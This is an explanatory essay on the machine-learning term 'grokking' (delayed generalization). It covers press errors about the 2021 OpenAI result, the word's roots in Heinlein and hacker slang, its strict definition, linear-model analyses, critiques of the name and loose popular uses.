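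Andrej Karpathy told a similar story in April 2019, before the grokking paper, in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a practical guide that advises readers to keep training when the validation loss seems to level off. He recalled accidentally leaving a model training over the winter break and finding in January that it was "SOTA" (state of the art). Nothing in the anecdote suggests that the model had memorized its data while failing on new examples, so this was not grokking in the strict sense. Power and colleagues wrote that practitioners were used to small late gains in validation accuracy. They were surprised by how large the gain was in their experiments and how late it came.

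### Checking the articles against the paper

The most common factual error is the date. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI researchers announced the result in January 2022, when the preprint appeared, but it had already been presented at a workshop in 2021. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review placed the original experiments "two years ago", which is also too late. Pearce and colleagues correctly gave the year as 2021.

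Calling the network a "language model", as MIT Technology Review did, is more misleading. The network had the same basic design as a language model, but it was not trained on sentences. According to the magazine, Burda and Edwards wanted to know how many example sums a model needs before it can add "any two numbers". The published addition task used only 97 numbers, which allow 9,409 possible sums. The same article mentions language models with up to a trillion parameters, about 2.5 million times as many as the network in the paper had.

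The claims about what the network could do afterwards are also too broad. Quanta Magazine wrote that it could "suddenly ace any test data", and Communications of the ACM credited it with near-perfect predictions on "all types of test data". The test data were only the missing entries of the same table, and nobody tested whether a network that had learned addition could do anything else.

MIT Technology Review wrote that models could seem to fail and then "all of a sudden just get it". The researchers are partly responsible for this wording, since their paper describes held-out accuracy that "suddenly begins to increase". But accuracy can begin to rise suddenly and still climb slowly, as it does in the famous graph. The forgotten run may have climbed faster, but nobody has published its curve. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, define grokking by the delay before held-out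 accuracy rises, not by how suddenly it rises.

The largest distortion comes from how the articles begin. MIT Technology Review moved within a few paragraphs from Burda and Edwards's arithmetic to the odd behaviour of "the largest models", and called grokking one of several such puzzles. It did not mention in that passage that the experiment used a tiny network or that the longest delays came from very small training sets. Quanta Magazine also started with the growing abilities of large networks and introduced OpenAI as the company behind ChatGPT, but it called the network small within the first few paragraphs and returned to scale near the end. Later work has supported that caution. Researchers have looked for grokking in larger models with mixed results, and in October 2026 Chopra was still studying it in small networks trained on modular arithmetic.

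## How "grokking" came to mean any sudden understanding

The name "grokking" already implied understanding before magazines covered the result. Robert Heinlein invented the verb "grok" for his 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, about a human raised on Mars. In the novel's Martian language, it literally means "to drink" and figuratively means to understand something so completely that you merge with it. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Grok*, science-fiction fans and counterculture writers soon took up the word, and the Oxford English Dictionary included it by 1989.

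Programmers also adopted the word. The Jargon File, a long-running dictionary of hacker slang, explains *grok* using the programming language LISP. Someone who knows LISP can write code in it if necessary, while someone who groks it has absorbed the whole way of thinking behind it. The entry contrasts this with "zen", slang for a similar understanding that comes in a single brief flash. It also records a weaker sense that programmers applied to software long before 2021, in which a compiler groks a data type if it can handle it.

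Reference works disagree about whether grokking is fast. World Wide Words defines it as gaining "an instant deep spiritual understanding" and quotes a passage in which Heinlein's hero "grokked at once" that some visiting doctors meant no harm. The hackers' sense is closer to slow absorption, which better fits a network that needs a million training steps.

### The human reading began with the researchers

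Power and colleagues don't mention Heinlein in the paper, and they use "grokking" in two slightly different ways. In the introduction, it means the late rise in held-out accuracy after severe overfitting. In the abstract, networks learn by "grokking" a pattern, which takes them from chance to perfect generalization, and this "can happen well past the point of overfitting". The abstract's wording already allows the looser sense, because it treats grokking as the learning itself, which is only sometimes delayed.

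Power went much further in the September 2022 talk transcribed by Girl Geek X. Power compared a network that only memorizes to a child who answers "10" to six plus four but has no idea how to add, and said the network that kept training had an "aha" moment. Power then read out Heinlein's definition and said this was exactly what these networks do.

Some evidence supported the comparison. Besides the circle of numbers in networks that had learned modular addition, the team had found subgroups and cosets in networks that combined permutations. Mathematicians use these groupings to describe the same structure. Power concluded that the network "became the knowledge it was trying to get", and told the audience to keep trying as the network had.

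The circle is real, and Nanda later showed how a network can use it to add. It is good reason to think the network had stopped relying on memorized answers, but it isn't evidence that the network tried or realized anything. The optimizer applied the same update rule before, during and after the supposed "aha" moment.

### Four conditions for the strict sense

The definition in the paper's introduction contains these four conditions:

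1. The network fits its training data.
2. Its performance on held-out data is still near chance.
3. That gap lasts for a long time.
4. The network then generalizes, as a result of further training.

The definition uses the word "suddenly" only for the moment when held-out accuracy begins to rise. In the famous graph, the rise takes up most of the run, so the list above does not require a fast rise. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) says in a footnote that it is "somewhat unclear" whether the definition requires a sharp transition, and it accepts gradual ones. It is also vague about the delay, which only has to be "non-trivial". Wikipedia's *Grokking (machine learning)* says that researchers do not use the word as a synonym for generalization.

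In an appendix, Power and colleagues distinguish their finding from earlier work by Neelakantan and others, which had a "grok-like" learning curve on an algorithmic task. They attribute that curve to difficulty in optimizing the network, whereas their own finding was about generalization. If a network struggles to fit its training data and then suddenly manages it, its learning curve can look just like grokking, but there was no earlier stage when it got the training answers right and the others wrong.

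Here is how some other things that people call grokking, or might, compare with the four conditions:

| Case | Fits training data first | Still near chance on held-out data | Long delay | Generalizes through further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ability that appears only in larger models | Not established | Only the smaller models | No | No |
| Induction heads | No | No | No | Yes, but without the delay |
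| A person's flash of insight | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Rarely |
| Better answers after longer reasoning | Not relevant | Usually not | No | No |
| Delayed generalization in linear models | Yes | Roughly, on accuracy | Yes, with barely enough data | Yes |

An ability that appears only in larger models is not enough to show grokking. Researchers train a small model and a large one, test both, and find that only the large one can do the task. The large model might have grokked during training, but nobody has watched a single network memorize the task and later generalize.

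Induction heads form quickly within one training run, but no memorization stage comes first, so their formation is a phase change and not grokking. A model that answers better after reasoning for longer is even less like grokking, because it uses more computation on one question while its weights stay fixed.

A person's insight is harder to classify. A pupil would meet all four conditions if they memorized a set of sums, failed on new ones, and finally saw how addition works after going over the same sums for weeks. Most flashes of insight don't meet all four. Often the person was also confused about the original examples, or understood because someone explained the idea differently, which is new information.

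### Linear models that grok "without understanding"

The name "grokking" fits linear models least well, because they can pass the test without doing anything that anybody would call insight. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a "student" model to copy a "teacher". Each model only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The student starts with the wrong weights and adjusts them to match the teacher's answers on random examples. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a small threshold, ε.

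The delay arises because the two losses weight the same error differently. If the training examples hardly vary in some direction, an error in that direction barely affects the training loss, so the student corrects it slowly. On new examples, though, it adds as much to the loss as an equal error in any other direction. If ν is the amount of variation in a direction and η is the learning rate, the training loss is roughly the average of νe^(−4ηνt) over all directions, and the held-out loss is roughly the average of e^(−4ηνt). Both fall steadily from the start, but the held-out loss falls more slowly.

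Accuracy hides this because training accuracy rises when the training loss falls below a threshold, and held-out accuracy rises later, when the held-out loss does the same. Nothing special happens to the student model at that point, and a different threshold would change when the jump appears. Levi and colleagues therefore call the apparent jump an artifact of how they defined accuracy.

They also derived the length of the delay. Let λ be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. When λ is below 1 and the threshold is very strict, the delay is approximately

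ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

With plenty of data, λ is close to 0 and the delay almost disappears. As λ approaches 1, the delay grows without limit. By this formula, the delay is more than a thousand times as long at λ = 0.9 as at λ = 0.1. When λ is above 1, there are too few examples to cover every direction, and the student never fully generalizes. This pattern resembles the 2021 result, in which the delays were longest just above the smallest training set that worked.

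When λ is below 1, the student has fewer weights than training examples, so it cannot memorize in the usual sense of storing arbitrary answers. It can fit the training data only by getting closer to the teacher's rule.

The linear model shows that a delayed rise in accuracy is not, by itself, evidence of a move from memorization to understanding. It doesn't prove that the transformers in the 2021 experiments were doing something equally simple. In the linear model without weight decay, held-out loss never rises, but in the famous run it rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. Levi and colleagues also point out that accuracy depends directly on loss in their model, which isn't true in general. And Nanda found a real change of method inside a transformer.

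Miller and colleagues also found delayed generalization in linear regression, though in a contrived setup. They used two training examples, added three useless inputs, and started the model with almost all its weight on those inputs. They found the same effect in a less contrived setup with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that makes predictions from how similar a new input is to the training examples. In these experiments the effect disappeared without some penalty on complexity, whereas Levi and colleagues found it with no weight decay. So similar curves can have different causes even in very simple models.

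In another experiment, Miller and colleagues took six small arithmetic tasks and padded each input with 10 to 40 random binary digits. The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing grew roughly exponentially with the number of irrelevant digits the neural network had to learn to ignore. "Learning to ignore" describes this case well, though it is a much less exciting term than "grokking".

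### Pope's objection to the name

In his July 2023 review of grokking papers, Quintin Pope called the name anthropomorphizing and potentially misleading. He compared it to "attention", the name for the part of a transformer that routes information from one piece of text to another. His worry was that people would take the connotations of "grokking" for properties of the networks. He listed three:

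- It suggests a sudden realization.
- It suggests progress from a state of confusion, which makes networks that grok sound better than networks that don't.
- People use it for a deep grasp of complicated subjects that matter, which makes the result sound relevant to how an AI system might come to master such subjects.

Pope had also heard people draw three conclusions from grokking. The first was that studying it could greatly advance AI by revealing how networks generalize. The second was that training for long enough might produce grokking in areas like language, along with sudden gains in ability or a loss of alignment. The third was that grokking shows how thinking about something for longer leads to deeper understanding.

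The last of these is a plain mistake, and the name probably encourages it. Training steps change a network's weights, so a network trained for another 100,000 steps has not spent that time thinking. The idea about language is a serious hypothesis, though the evidence for it is weak so far, and someone could arrive at it from the training curve without hearing the word "grokking". Pope's only evidence that the name caused any of these beliefs was having heard people express them.

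A reader who works in machine learning asked Pope whether deliberately seeking grokking would give better performance than improving the training setup. Pope thought it wouldn't, because grokking by definition requires a network to memorize first, and someone who wants good performance should aim for a network that generalizes immediately. On this view, a network that groks is worse than one that generalizes immediately, although the name suggests the opposite.

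Pope's substitute was "eventual recovery from overfitting", which he said helped him think about the experiments more clearly. The phrase is accurate, but "eventual" could suggest that recovery always comes if you wait, and some of the 2021 networks never generalized. One commenter liked it but wanted a short name as well. Another suggestion was "delayed generalisation", which is more precise than "grokking" and emphasizes the delay instead of the speed of the change. It is probably the best description of the three, but it hasn't replaced "grokking", which is a single memorable word that research papers already used.

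Some people also think the likeness to human learning is real. When Nanda published his analysis of modular addition in 2022, a commenter asked about human grokking, since everybody has had "aha" moments. Another remembered how rewarding it felt, as a small child, to work out how the digits change in a long list of whole numbers. A third described seeing an unfamiliar foreign word several times, then inferring its meaning from what the contexts had in common.

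Nanda replied that the shared name might be just "a vague analogy", but he guessed that there might be something similar in the phase change. He suggested that a partly formed explanation becomes more useful as it improves, so learning reinforces it faster and faster until things seem to click. He was less sure that people learn by staring at the same examples until that happens. When he understands something new, it feels as if he is fitting it into structures already in his mind, whereas his networks started from scratch. The commenter who raised the subject had noticed another difference, that people understand faster if someone describes the rule to them.

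### Loose uses in 2025 and 2026

Some loose uses of "grok" have nothing to do with the research. Someone who says they finally grok tax law is using Heinlein's verb, as programmers have for decades. *To Grok Grokking* (2026), a paper about delayed generalization in another kind of linear model, uses the old verb and then the research term in its title. The two senses are easy to confuse in an argument. Two users in a forum thread from around August 2024 could both have been right, because they were using the word in different senses. One wrote that AI "doesn't grok anything" because it has no capability of understanding. The other, who posts as Hackworth, answered with a passage from a research paper about validation accuracy improving long after the training loss levels off.

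Other people do borrow the finding, but overstate it. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer who hosts a podcast on AI for the firm Paul, Weiss, devoted the episode of 25 September 2025, *Understanding Grokking*, to it (Forrest, 2025). She correctly identified the novel the word comes from and explained that a network can overfit and later generalize. But she described grokking as models continuing to learn after people think training has stopped, with the weights changing on their own. She advised compliance staff to ask whether the model they are using is still the one that someone tested.

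The question is sensible because companies do update their models, but grokking is a poor reason to ask it. In the 2021 experiments, the weights changed because an optimizer was still running. A deployed model cannot grok unless someone trains it further. The advice makes more sense during development, when another week of training may make earlier test results out of date. Forrest also said that grokking "blows the concept of memorization out of the water" and that today's models do not memorize, but in the strict sense, a network must memorize before it can grok.

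Software Wrighter Lab's *ML Frontier #05*, posted on 23 April 2026, uses the term more carefully. Its heading pairs "grokking" with "delayed generalization", and it lists whether large language models grok during pretraining as an open question. It then describes possible "local grokking events" as capabilities that appear abruptly after a long latent phase. That description includes the delay but not the memorization, so it would also cover an ability that a model simply took a long time to learn.

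Others treat grokking as a goal. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a 2024 proposal revised in May 2025 and labeled speculative, Gwern suggests training very large networks with high learning rates and strong regularization to trigger "catapulting/grokking", in the hope that they would generalize more as people do. In an undated article, *What Is Grokking in AI?*, the software company Taskade asks how many models researchers have stopped training just before they would have grokked. This assumes that an overfitted model will generalize if it is trained for longer, and there is usually no reason to think so.

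A personal blog post from July 2025, *Elon Musk names his AI Grok. What is Grok?*, has the simplest version of the loose sense. It defines delayed generalization reasonably well, then calls it "the AI equivalent of Enlightenment". Specialists can sound similar when introducing the subject. On his AI safety podcast in April 2024, Filan (2024) spoke of networks that "suddenly switch to understanding" the real solution, before interviewing a researcher about the mechanism.

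These examples show that people use the word loosely, but not how often. They also loosen it in different ways. The blogger kept the sudden insight, Forrest kept the learning that goes on longer than expected, and Gwern kept the prospect of better generalization.

### The Grok chatbot

The blog post also wrongly says that Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, was named after the research finding. Both names come from Heinlein's verb. Musk's company xAI announced Grok on 3 November 2023, more than two years after OpenAI researchers had presented their result. Earlier in 2023, Musk had talked about calling his planned chatbot "TruthGPT".

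xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) says the company modelled the chatbot on Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but doesn't explain the name. The Conversation gave the verb's dictionary meaning at the time and credited Heinlein. Two years later Forrest correctly told her listeners that grokking was separate from the chatbot, but she didn't know whether the names had a common source. She added that Grok presumably experiences grokking, like every other highly capable model, though no one has shown grokking in the strict sense in any large language model.

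The one link between the two is Igor Babuschkin, an author of the 2021 paper who later co-founded xAI. Nolan (2025) quotes him defending the company in a dispute over Grok's instructions. According to The Decoder, he was responsible for engineering, infrastructure and applied AI projects at xAI before he left to start an investment fund focused on AI safety. His work on both projects does not show that he suggested the name Grok, since Musk and many programmers would have known the verb anyway.
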